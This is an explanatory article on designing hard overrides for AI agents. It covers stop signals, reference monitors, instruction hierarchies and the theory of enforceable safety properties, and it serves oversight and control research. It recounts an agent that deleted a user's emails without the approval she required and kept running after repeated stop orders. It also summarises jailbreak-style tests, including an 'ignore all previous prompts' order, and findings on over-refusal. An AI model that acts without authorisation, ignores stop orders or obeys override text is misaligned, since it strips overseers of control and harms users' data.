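# Hard-priority overrides of AI model outputs: how to design them and check that they hold

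## What a hard override is

A hard override is a mechanism outside an AI model that stops, replaces or blocks the model's output, whatever that output contains. Examples include an emergency stop button for a chatbot and a rule in payment software that rejects any transfer above a set sum, however persuasive the text an AI assistant attached to the request. Anyone who lets an AI system act on real accounts will probably want several overrides, and two of them will eventually conflict. Designers therefore rank them so that each override takes precedence over those below it, and all of them take precedence over the model. This arrangement is called a priority interrupt stack (or interrupt stack), after the way a computer's processor handles urgent signals. There is no established literature under that name, and most of what a builder needs comes from older work on computer security and safety-critical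 control, and from recent work on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs (alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), had an agent of this kind sorting her mail. It was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and can work with mail, calendars and files. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his weblog, Yue wrote that she had asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began to delete anyway. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02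 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands throughout. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not already on a keep list.

Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed every process on the machine. She later told the agent that nothing short of that had worked, in a message included in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

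Accounts of the damage differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quoted the researcher Kate Crawford, who told an audience in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent removed hundreds of messages from the inbox, some trashed and some archived. This is the most believable of the three accounts because the agent's command had a cut-off date and a keep list, so it did not cover the whole inbox.

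The agent acted without the approval Yue had demanded, and then three typed orders to stop had no visible effect. Yue has publicly explained only the first failure. Both failures are easier to understand if you know how such an agent works.

### Tokens, tool calls and the harness

A language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every possible next token, P(next token | all tokens so far). Ordinary software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again, repeating this for each token in the reply. The model's only memory of the conversation is this sequence, called the context. The maximum length of the context is called the context window.

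This loop alone cannot touch a mailbox. For that, the model needs a harness, which is ordinary software that feeds it text, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as "send message" with a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness detects the request in the model's output, carries it out, appends the result to the context as text and starts the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces an answer that contains no further request, and the whole sequence is called a run. Yue's agent made its tool calls as shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. One of them searched her inbox for up to twenty messages at a time.

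The harness has control at many points during a run, including between two tokens, when the model is not computing anything, and between a tool call and its execution, when the call is still only text. A hard override acts at one of these points. It does not need to persuade or outwit the model, because the model cannot generate another token or send another message unless the harness allows it.

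An override that halts only the model does not stop a tool that is already running. Another comment in Yue's screenshot read "Keep looping until we clear everything old", which suggests that the command contained a loop. If it did, the command would have gone on deleting after the model was halted, because it needed no further tokens from the model.

### The lost instruction

Yue attributed the first failure to compaction. When a long run threatens to fill the context window, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to JPEG compression, which keeps most of a picture but loses some detail. Yue had given her instruction in the chat, so it was among the text that compaction could shorten. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the summary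 no longer included the instruction to wait for her word.

She had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks beforehand without trouble, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Those weeks provided very little evidence of how the workflow would perform on the real inbox. If her account is right, the test inbox never filled the context window, so the step that failed never ran during testing.

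The account is plausible but unproven. Yue also told a questioner that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but might have missed one and had not worked this part out. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". This reply is weak evidence either way, though it seems to contradict the compaction account, because Yue's question had just restated the instruction. A model with that question in its context could produce the same apology whether or not the original instruction had survived.

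The agent then wrote the rule into its memory file as a permanent rule. The harness reloads this file into the context, so the rule is no longer lost in compaction. But the rule is still text that the model reads. Whether the model puts it ahead of a half-finished task depends on trained priority, a ranking of instructions that the model has learned to follow and that nothing outside the model enforces.

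### Why the stop messages did not stop the run

OpenClaw had a hard override for this situation. A user could type "/stop" in the chat, and the harness would abort the run, clear the queue of waiting messages and stop any subordinate agents that the run had started. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days around the incident, shows that six bare words also worked: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The old code trimmed the spaces around a message, converted it to lower case and checked whether the whole message matched one of the six. "STOP" would therefore have halted the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" and Yue's other two orders were not on the list.

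The change added over a dozen phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and made the comparison ignore trailing punctuation. At that stage, the developers' tests still required "do not do that" to have no effect. They reversed this shortly afterwards, and the release notes for test version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) include that exact phrase along with stop words in other languages.

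| Yue's message | Original six words | First code change | Release notes for 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | no match | no match | match |
| "Stop don't do anything" | no match | match | match |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | no match | match | match |

Neither the code change nor the release notes mention Yue, but her three messages are now stop phrases, nearly word for word, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. We don't know which version she was running, so the mismatch is the most likely explanation of the second failure but isn't confirmed.

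Another setting determines what happened to her messages after they failed the comparison. OpenClaw queues ordinary messages that arrive during a run. A copy of its January 2026 documentation in a derivative project, OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), gives the default at that time as "collect", which means the harness holds new messages until the current run ends and then delivers them together. Under that setting, the model would have read Yue's orders after it had finished deleting. The default has since changed to "steer". According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, the harness now inserts a new message into the active run before the model's next decision, though tools that are already running finish first. The message is added to the context as a user message, according to OpenClaw's *Queue steering*. A stop order that doesn't match the list therefore reaches the model sooner now, and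 the model then decides how to respond.

### In-band and out-of-band signals

Engineers call a signal in-band if it travels through the text the model reads and writes, and out-of-band if it uses a channel the model does not handle. Yue's original instruction was in-band, and so is the rule in the agent's memory file. Killing the processes was out-of-band because the operating system did it, and no text in the model's context could have changed the outcome.

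OpenClaw's developers correctly call "/stop" out-of-band, even though the user types it into the same chat window as everything else. Whether a signal is out-of-band depends on which component acts on it, and here the harness compares the message with the list and aborts the run without consulting the model. But because the same window carries both kinds of signal, the user cannot see which kind a given message will be. In February 2026, the harness treated "stop" as a command but passed "stop openclaw" to the model.

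A longer list narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The developers kept strict matching of whole messages, with some reason, since "stop sending the newsletter to Ana" is an ordinary instruction and a harness that halted at every message containing "stop" would be tiresome to use. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, has added "halt" and dropped "wait", but a person watching her mail disappear won't check the list first. OpenClaw's browser interface has a better solution, a Stop button that calls the abort function directly, so the user doesn't need to know the right phrase.

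Even a harness with a good out-of-band stop can leave part of the stopping to the model. According to the same help page, users should ask the agent to kill any background processes it has started, which is an in-band request to the component they are trying to stop.

### What a processor does when something interrupts it

An interrupt is a signal that suspends the current activity so that a handler can run first. Processors have worked this way for decades. Suppose a program is adding up a column of figures when a network card receives data. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

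1. The card raises an electrical signal on a line to the processor.
2. The processor completes the instruction it is executing and saves its place in the program, together with its status flags.
3. It looks up the address of the handler for that signal and jumps there. The handler is a short routine that someone wrote in advance, in this case to fetch the data from the card.
4. The handler saves any other registers (the processor's small internal stores) that it needs to use, does its work and puts the old values back.
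5. A special return instruction restores the saved place and flags, and the addition continues with the next figure.

The program being interrupted has no say in any of this. It contains no line that asks whether someone would like to interrupt.

Several signals can arrive close together, so each has a priority level. A warning of power failure can interrupt the handler for the network card, but a keystroke has to wait for that handler to finish. Software can also set a mask, which makes the processor ignore or postpone certain interrupts, for instance during a few instructions that must run without a break. Hardware faults are too serious to postpone, so they use the non-maskable interrupt, which the ordinary mask does not affect. On Intel's x86 processors, however, a second non-maskable interrupt has to wait while the handler for the first is still running.

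Much of this applies to an agent. The harness corresponds to the processor, and the model's run to the interrupted program. A stop phrase is a signal, and its handler is the code that aborts the run and clears the queue. The "collect" setting works like a mask on everything the user types except the listed stop phrases, which are non-maskable. An interrupt differs from priority in a queue because it pre-empts work that is already running. OpenClaw's queue also has priorities, and lets foreground work overtake background work by up to thirty seconds, but the stop command can interrupt a turn that has started, while queued work cannot, however urgent it is. The stop latency, which is the time the interruption takes, depends on where in the cycle the harness checks for signals.

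The analogy with a processor fails when the interrupted work resumes. A processor continues where it stopped, with the same values in its registers, so the addition finishes late but gives the same result. An interrupted model resumes with changed text in its context, such as a half-sentence that the harness cut off, a new message from the user, or a notice that an action failed. In OpenClaw, for example, when a steered message causes the harness to skip some tool calls, the harness writes artificial error results for them so that every request in the transcript still has a reply. Those errors become part of the model's context. Since each new token depends on the whole context, the interruption changes how the run continues.

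A processor interrupt is designed to let a program resume exactly where it stopped. A harness could do the same for a model by restoring the context as it was before the interrupt, since the context is only a list of tokens. This is usually a mistake when the model has just tried to do something forbidden. The model would have the same text in its context that led it to the blocked action, with the same probabilities as before, and would quite likely request that action again. The designer therefore has to choose what to put in the context instead.

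### What makes a checker trustworthy

Stop signals come from a person who has noticed a problem, but most overrides have to work with nobody watching, so they need a component that checks each action as it comes up. Computer security has had a standard for such a component since 1972, when James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force. To let users with different clearances share one machine, he proposed a reference monitor, which sits between programs and data and decides whether to allow each access. He required it to have three properties.

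Every action must pass through the checker, a property security engineers call complete mediation. A design can easily miss this. Yue's agent deleted messages through shell commands, so a check attached to a dedicated "delete message" tool would not have caught the deletions.

It must also be tamper-proof, meaning that the programs it controls cannot alter it. A rule in OpenClaw's memory file does not meet this requirement, because the agent can edit that file. The agent wrote the rule there itself, and the same permission would let it delete the rule.

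Lastly, the checker must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. OpenClaw's original stop check easily meets this requirement, since it only compared a message with six words and a reader can verify it in a minute. It still failed the user, because the six words didn't match what a frightened person types. Anderson's third property lets a builder establish that a checker follows its rules, but not that the rules cover the right cases. Simplicity can make those cases harder to cover, since a short rule leaves more of them out.

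### An office assistant with four ranked requirements

Consider an assistant at a small company that reads and sends mail and transfers money. Its owner sets four requirements, highest first.

1. When an authorised person gives the stop signal, everything halts.
2. Transfers to any one recipient on any one day total no more than €5,000.
3. No personal data goes to a recipient whom the company has not approved.
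4. The assistant finishes the task it was given.

The order means that a lower requirement never excuses a breach of a higher one. If paying an invoice would take the assistant over the cap, it must leave the invoice unpaid. Finishing the task comes last, even though it is the only reason to have the assistant. Similarly, a lift exists to carry passengers, but its doors must be shut before it moves.

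Suppose a supplier sends two €3,000 invoices on the same morning. When the assistant requests the first transfer, the harness checks its running total for that recipient, finds that the payment would bring it to €3,000, and allows it because the limit is €5,000. The second payment would bring the total to €6,000, so the harness refuses it. A checker that looked at each transfer separately would have allowed both. The harness also has to store the total itself. If the only record of the first payment were a line in the model's context, compaction could remove it, as Yue says it removed her instruction, and the harness would treat the second payment as the first of the day.

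The same supplier then asks for the home address of the employee who placed the order, and the assistant drafts a reply that includes it. The third requirement applies. To enforce it, the harness has to recognise a home address in free text and look up whether the company has approved the supplier, rather than compute a sum. If the owner reads the draft and types "no, stop that", the first requirement also applies, provided that someone has set up the system to pass that message to the harness as a signal.

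## Asking the model to respect an order, or enforcing it from outside

The owner of the office assistant could type the four requirements into the model's instructions, in order, and add that a higher one always wins. This takes a minute and needs no new software, but it relies entirely on trained priority, because the harness would still carry out any action the model output. Alternatively, the harness could check each transfer and message itself, which takes more work and covers fewer situations. To choose between them, the owner needs to know how a model learns to rank instructions and how reliably it does so.

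### How a model learns whose instruction counts

The harness adds special markers to the model's context to show where each part comes from. The system message usually holds the standing rules of whoever runs the application. The user's messages come after it, along with any text that tools return, such as an email the assistant has opened. The markers affect the model's behavior only because developers train it on conversations in which two parts conflict, and adjust it until it tends to follow the higher-ranked part.

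In *SoFA*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) described an early method for this. They first tested existing models on 55 rules, each requiring a particular sentence under particular conditions, such as at the end of any answer about diet. A model passed if it included the sentence when the rule applied and left it out when the rule did not, for example when the question was about photosynthesis. About half of the questions where the rule applied also urged the model to break it. No model passed more than 40% of the time. GPT-4 handled these conflicts better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but scored lower overall because it did worse on questions the rules didn't cover.

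Lu and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 20,000 rules and 42,000 requests. Some requests fell within a rule's scope, some fell outside it, and about 8,000 were attempts to make the model break it. The same model answered each request after reasoning in writing about what the user wanted, which rules applied and whether they conflicted. Its prompt gave the ranking as "Constitutional Rules ≥ The On-the-fly Rule > Instructions", so general principles came first, then the rule for that conversation, then the user's instructions. Finally, they trained other models on the rules, requests and answers, without the written reasoning. Training like this makes a model more likely to follow the higher-ranked instruction, at least in conversations that resemble its training examples.

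Another early experiment shows why a model that obeys orders won't necessarily rank them. In *Nevermind*, Kim (2024) told models never to output the word "sandwich", then told them to ignore all previous prompts and repeat a phrase about sandwiches. The larger models obeyed the second order more readily, and Kim concluded that safety measures belong outside the model. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both orders came from the same user in the same message, so neither outranked the other. Kim concedes that the correct response is questionable.

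### The orders that developers publish

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) explains that general goals need a ranking underneath them because they are "too broad to dictate specific actions in complex scenarios". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the ranking the chain of command. It separates hard rules, which are "not overridable by users or developers", from defaults that either can change. For example, a user can override a default against abuse by asking for a humorous insult, but can't override the hard rule against helping with a bomb.

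UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* gives the upper levels as "root/system/developer/user". The lower end appears in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, which puts guidelines below users and has the model ignore untrusted data by default. Put together, the order looks like this:

| Level | What belongs there | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Hard rules in the Model Spec itself | Nothing |
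| System | Other hard rules from OpenAI | No developer or user |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds the application | Higher levels only |
| User | The user's instructions, and defaults such as truthfulness | For the defaults, an explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Defaults such as tone and style | An explicit instruction, or context alone |
| No authority | Instructions inside web pages, emails and other tool text | The model ignores these by default |

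In February 2025, explicit instructions also took precedence over implicit ones at the same level. If that didn't settle a conflict, the later instruction took precedence.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The document now rests on five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it includes explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Model Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. But OpenAI moved one principle, on controlling and communicating side effects, from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. This may make little practical difference, but it shows that a developer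 can change a rule's rank without consulting the businesses that depend on it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models serves the same purpose. It puts more weight on character and virtue than on rules of action, as thezvi observes, but it too has a short list of hard constraints that no instruction should override.

Under OpenAI's order, the office assistant's €5,000 cap would be a developer instruction. An employee could not lift it, and a sentence in a supplier's email claiming to lift it would have no authority. But only OpenAI can write root-level rules, so even the instruction the owner ranks first would remain below them.

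### How well models keep to a written order

When OpenAI published the October revision of its Model Spec, it said that current models did not yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In March, OpenAI had given several reasons why a model might not follow the spec. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no training process covers every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

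Builders often rewrite an instruction more firmly when a model disobeys it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the effect of such rewriting. They ran 13 models on fixed sets of requests and changed only the system prompt. The prompts came in eight families, which told the model to prioritize refusing, answering, asking for clarification, and so on. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a default action for doubtful cases.

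The two terms in the title come from signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty. Discriminability is how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. Response bias is how readily it refuses anything. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

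where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and about 84% becomes 1). A higher d′ means better discriminability. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything.

Replacing vague prompts with explicit prompts that included a default lowered the average c, which measures bias against refusing, from 0.506 to 0.363. Average d′, which measures how well a model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For a model with exactly those averages, refusals of unsafe requests would rise from 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe requests from 4.6% to 5.8%. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe, the explicit prompt would stop about one more unsafe request in every 2,000 requests and refuse about 24 more safe ones. When so few requests are unsafe, the change is not worthwhile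 unless answering an unsafe request does great harm.

The choice of prompt family had a similar effect. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusing first than under those that put answering first, while the changes in d′ were smaller and varied between models. Stronger wording of a rule in a prompt will therefore probably make the model more cautious without making it much better at spotting the cases the rule covers, such as drafts that contain personal data.

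The finding has limits. Because of cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three frontier models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each, and they did not test agents with tools. Their figures are also a poor measure of how often models obey a ranking. The automated judge labelled a reply as preserving the instruction hierarchy only if the reply itself mentioned priority, so a model that silently followed the higher instruction got a different label. Prompts that told the model to follow the hierarchy raised the share of replies labelled as preserving it from 1.3% to 9.1%. One human checked 105 of the judge's labels and agreed with 72.

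### A written hard stop that only some models need

Some prompts do much better than others. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) tested one that worked well against internal safety collapse, a failure in which a model writes harmful text because a legitimate job seems to need it. A typical case is a test file for a toxicity detector, with a harmful question and an empty answer field. The program reports an error until something fills the field. Nobody asks the model for harmful text, but it writes some to clear the error.

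Pan and colleagues gave seven models 300 such tasks each. With no safety prompt, the models produced seriously harmful content 71.2% of the time. A general prompt telling them to check for and refuse harmful requests reduced this only to 55.0%. The SafeRedirect prompt reduced it to 8.0%. That prompt describes the situation in detail, then tells the model to let the test fail, output "Refused." and leave the empty fields alone.

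They call the instruction to output "Refused." a hard stop, but it relies on the model to recognise the situation and produce the word itself. Nothing outside the model enforces it, so it isn't a hard override in the sense used here. To see which instructions mattered, they removed or simplified one part of the prompt at a time and retested three of the models. The table gives the percentage of tasks with seriously harmful output.

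| Prompt | Grok 4.1 Fast | MiniMax M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 90.7 | 69.3 | 82.3 |
| Full SafeRedirect prompt | 4.0 | 26.7 | 3.0 |
| Without permission to fail the test | 49.3 | 40.3 | 19.3 |
| Without the written hard stop | 81.7 | 40.3 | 2.7 |
| Without the order to leave fields empty | 3.0 | 50.3 | 23.3 |
| With a general description of the situation | 90.3 | 50.0 | 15.3 |

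Removing the hard stop made Grok almost as unsafe as it was with no safety prompt, but Kimi did just as well without the hard stop. The order to leave the fields empty showed the reverse pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that models process safety instructions through at least two different channels, but that is a lot to infer from three models. A prompt that works on one model may still fail on another, and a builder who tested only on Kimi could have deleted the hard stop without seeing that it made Grok safer. Every rule that exists only as text should therefore be tested again whenever the model changes.

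The prompt behind Pan and colleagues' 8.0% average probably also makes the model refuse some harmless work, which none of their four research questions covers. It instructs the model to refuse whenever a task needs "harmful, toxic, or anomalous content" for testing, and an engineer's request for faulty temperature readings to test an alarm would fit that description. Given Gupta and Tanwisuth's results, it would be useful to know how much of the improvement comes from a greater readiness to refuse.

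### The best case for training

The strongest argument for trained priority is that a rule in software covers only the cases its author thought of, and office work keeps producing others. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from the October Model Spec. In one, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. Another user wants a birthday invitation for a friend who has recently stopped drinking, and the model should suggest ramen and mini-golf without saying why. It's hard to imagine anyone writing a filter for that second message in advance, since the private fact would come through in what the invitation said about the evening.

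In another example, which resembles the office assistant's own job, a user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if the bank details have changed. Fraudsters often send a real supplier's invoice with a different account number, and a cap on the amount would let that payment through. A model that reads the whole message might notice that something is wrong.

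These examples show what OpenAI wants its models to do, but they do not measure how often the models do it. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) provides some favourable evidence, although it argues against relying on the model. Before the main experiment, Fokou ran attacks on agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three models refused every harmful action, with or without an external checker and with or without safety instructions in the prompt. This suggests that the models' training worked well against those attacks, but it is not evidence that written rules help, because removing the safety instructions made no difference. In a brief manual test, a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files.

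### What Parallax measured and what it asserts

Fokou points out that a model reads its safety rules and an attacker's text in the same way, as tokens in one context, so an attacker whose text takes control of the model also controls whether it obeys the rules. He concludes that one part of a system should reason without being able to act, and a separate part should carry out actions without doing any reasoning.

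The OpenParallax program runs the model in a separate process that cannot access files or run tools. The model can only send proposed actions to a second process, which checks them before carrying them out. The second process applies fixed rules first, then pattern-matching and a trained classifier. A second language model examines doubtful cases without seeing the conversation, and a person decides the few that remain. If any stage breaks down, the system blocks the action.

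To test the checker, Fokou bypassed the model and sent the checker 280 harmful tool calls, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. In its default configuration, the checker blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. In its strictest configuration, it blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

Fokou also writes that safety instructions in a prompt "provide zero protection" once an attacker has compromised the model. His experiment could not test this because it included no model to read the instructions. The claim is true given his definition of a compromised model. But real attacks often succeed only partially, and a model that resists nine misleading emails out of ten still gives some protection.

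Early tests exposed gaps in the rules, such as credential files that no rule covered. Fokou filled those gaps and added 17 attack patterns before he obtained the results above, so a new set of attacks would probably get through more often. Zero wrongly blocked actions out of 50 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

Parallax does establish that no text in the model's context can let it skip the checker, because the model has no other route to a tool. But the checker can still decide wrongly. In Fokou's breakdown of which stage blocked each of the 280 calls, fixed rules account for only 43 and the second language model for 73. The three attacks that succeeded in the default configuration did so because that second model misjudged them. External enforcement guarantees that a check takes place, but when the checker is a language model, it can be wrong for some of the same reasons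 as the first model.

### Choosing for each constraint

A constraint is a good candidate for enforcement when the harness can check whether an action breaks it from facts the harness holds itself. The €5,000 cap qualifies because the harness keeps the running total. Allowed and forbidden totals do not overlap, so there is no trade-off between missed breaches and false alarms of the kind Gupta and Tanwisuth measured. Enforcement also needs complete mediation, because a cap on the transfer tool achieves little if the assistant can log in to the bank's website through a browser.

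Then the check has to be worth its cost. Roughly, this is true when

B × L > W × C + K

where B is the number of breaches that the check would prevent in a year, L is the loss from each, W is the number of legitimate actions it would wrongly block, C is the cost of each of those, and K is the yearly cost of building and maintaining the check. For honest mistakes, the owner can estimate B from past runs. For deliberate attacks, past runs are a poor guide, because someone who finds an email that fools the model can send it again the next day. If outsiders stand to gain from breaking a constraint, the owner should estimate B as if the model were already on their side. This is where Fokou's assumption of a fully compromised agent is the right one, even though it exaggerates the usual case.

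By this test, the owner should enforce the stop signal and the cap. The third requirement, on personal data, has to be split, because the harness can look up approved recipients but any filter for personal data in free text will miss some of it. The owner could instead have the harness hold all mail to unapproved recipients until someone has read it, which is easy to enforce but delays a lot of harmless mail. The owner has to rely on training to get the task finished, because a check that only blocks actions can't make the assistant do its work.

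Most systems will therefore need both methods. OpenAI uses both in its own products, running monitoring and policy enforcement alongside the model's trained behaviour. Even a constraint that the harness enforces should appear in the model's instructions. An assistant told about the cap can pay the supplier's first €3,000 invoice and write to say that the second will follow tomorrow. Otherwise it would request the second transfer, be refused and perhaps try again, without telling the supplier about the delay.

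## Which constraints can be enforced without exception

Suppose the owner of the office assistant adds a fifth rule: after each payment to a supplier, the assistant must eventually send that supplier a confirmation. The harness carries out every payment and message, so it has all the information it needs, but it can't enforce this rule the way it enforces the €5,000 cap. It enforces the cap by refusing any payment that would exceed it. When a confirmation is missing, there is no action to refuse, and the assistant hasn't definitely broken the rule because it may still send the confirmation later. Computer scientists have worked out which rules have this problem, and their results show how much a designer can promise by calling an override "hard".

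### Traces and bad prefixes

A trace is the sequence of actions that take effect during a run, and a prefix is any opening part of a trace. Formally, a rule is the set P of traces it permits. Traces can be infinite, since nothing fixes in advance when an assistant will stop working. A finite prefix is bad if no continuation of it belongs to P.

Two payments of €3,000 to one supplier on the same day form a bad prefix for the cap. Whatever the assistant does afterwards, it has sent that supplier more than €5,000 that day. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix, so that each violation becomes recognisable at some definite moment in a finite history. In symbols, for every trace x,

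x ∉ P ⇒ there is a number n such that x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y

"Safety" is a technical word here. "Send no mail on Tuesdays" is a safety property, although it protects nobody.

The confirmation rule requires that something eventually happen, which makes it a liveness property rather than a safety property. The owner's fourth requirement, to finish the task, is another example. No finite trace is a bad prefix for the confirmation rule, because a confirmation can still follow a payment even after a thousand unrelated actions. The rule fails only in an endless trace where the confirmation never comes. A limit on the number of steps turns such a rule into a safety property. If the assistant must confirm a payment within its next ten actions, a tenth action without a confirmation completes a bad prefix.

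### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break a rule. It proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so it can enforce only rules that each run meets or breaks by itself. It has no information about future steps, and the program might end at any moment, so it must stop a run that would be unacceptable if it ended there, even if later steps might have corrected the problem. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it. Any rule that can be enforced within these limits is a safety property.

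A monitor that checks only a single run can't enforce some rules that an office would want. Suppose suppliers must learn nothing about the payroll file from the assistant's mail, and the assistant tells a supplier that a meeting is on Tuesday. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the assistant would have written if the payroll file had been different. The monitor can't check that because it involves other possible runs, but it can enforce a cruder rule that prevents the same leak.

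Schneider's example of such a rule is that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits every step. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to "file read", where it permits every step except sending and terminates the program if it tries to send. Under this rule, an assistant that had opened one attachment could not send mail for the rest of the run.

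Another of his examples resembles the confirmation rule. Once a customer has paid for a service, the only action the provider may take is to deliver it. A monitor can enforce this by blocking every other action, but the provider can still keep the money and do nothing. A guarantee of delivery would not be a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop the provider could not enforce it.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a shared resource longer than a set number of seconds. A violation is easy to recognise, but terminating the program doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by preventing the next step. The same distinction affects how the owner should word the stop requirement. The harness can enforce "No new action starts after the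 stop signal" by refusing each new action. It may not be able to enforce "Everything ends within two seconds", because a tool that is already running can continue without the harness's approval.

Schneider also showed that several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their rules, because a step goes ahead only when every monitor permits it. Overrides that can only block actions therefore don't need to be ranked against each other to decide whether an action goes ahead. Ranking matters once an override can require an action that another forbids.

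The theorem also assumes complete mediation, which is hard to achieve for a rule about sending messages. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send one, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

### Holding an action back and releasing it later

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed that edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress an action and insert it later, can enforce more than safety properties. Schneider's limit to safety properties still holds for monitors with simpler responses, though many security researchers had believed it held for all monitors.

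An edit automaton can enforce the confirmation rule. When the assistant requests a payment, the automaton stores the request without carrying it out. Other actions pass through. When the assistant requests the confirmation, the automaton releases the stored payment and then the confirmation. If the assistant never requests a confirmation, the money never leaves the account. The actions that take effect therefore always obey the rule, even though the automaton can't predict what the assistant will do.

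Ligatti and colleagues studied what they call infinite renewal properties. Roughly, a permitted endless run must keep returning to a point where nothing is outstanding. In the example, this happens whenever the assistant has confirmed all its payments so far.

This only works if the action can wait, which is often a problem for an AI agent. Each tool call normally returns a result, such as a transfer number, that the model may need for the next step. If the harness has only stored the payment, it has to report that the payment is pending. A model that waits for the payment to go through before confirming it will then wait forever, because the harness won't send the payment until the model confirms it. Some agent systems do hold effects back, but the designer has to choose actions that can be delayed.

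### What a gate can guarantee

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a July preprint, applies this theory to AI agents that use tools. It models enforcement as a gate that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before the action takes effect. The gate bases its decision on the actions that have already taken effect, the new proposal and the answers to questions such as "does this message contain personal data?". A blocked action has no effect outside the system, so it can't complete a bad prefix.

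Ray requires a gate to be sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the actions that take effect never form a bad prefix, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it passes every action unchanged, at every step, whenever the proposals obey the rule. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

Ray's Theorem 1 shows that a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate has enough memory of the right kind to tell good prefixes from bad ones. The theorem assumes that the rule permits at least one trace and that the gate always gets correct answers to its queries. Theorists say such a gate has an oracle.

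One half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the prefix so far and blocks an action exactly when it would make the prefix bad. The gate therefore prevents every bad prefix and leaves runs that obey the rule unchanged.

The other half shows that no gate works for a rule that isn't a safety property. For such a rule, there is a forbidden endless trace x with no bad prefix. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one by one:

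1. At any step, the actions so far are also the beginning of some permitted trace, because they don't form a bad prefix.
2. If the agent were following that permitted trace, transparency would require the gate to allow the next action.
3. The gate has exactly the same information in both cases, so it allows the action here too.
4. This holds at every step, so the whole forbidden trace takes effect and the gate is not sound.

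A gate that makes some of its decisions at random doesn't escape this argument, as Ray also shows.

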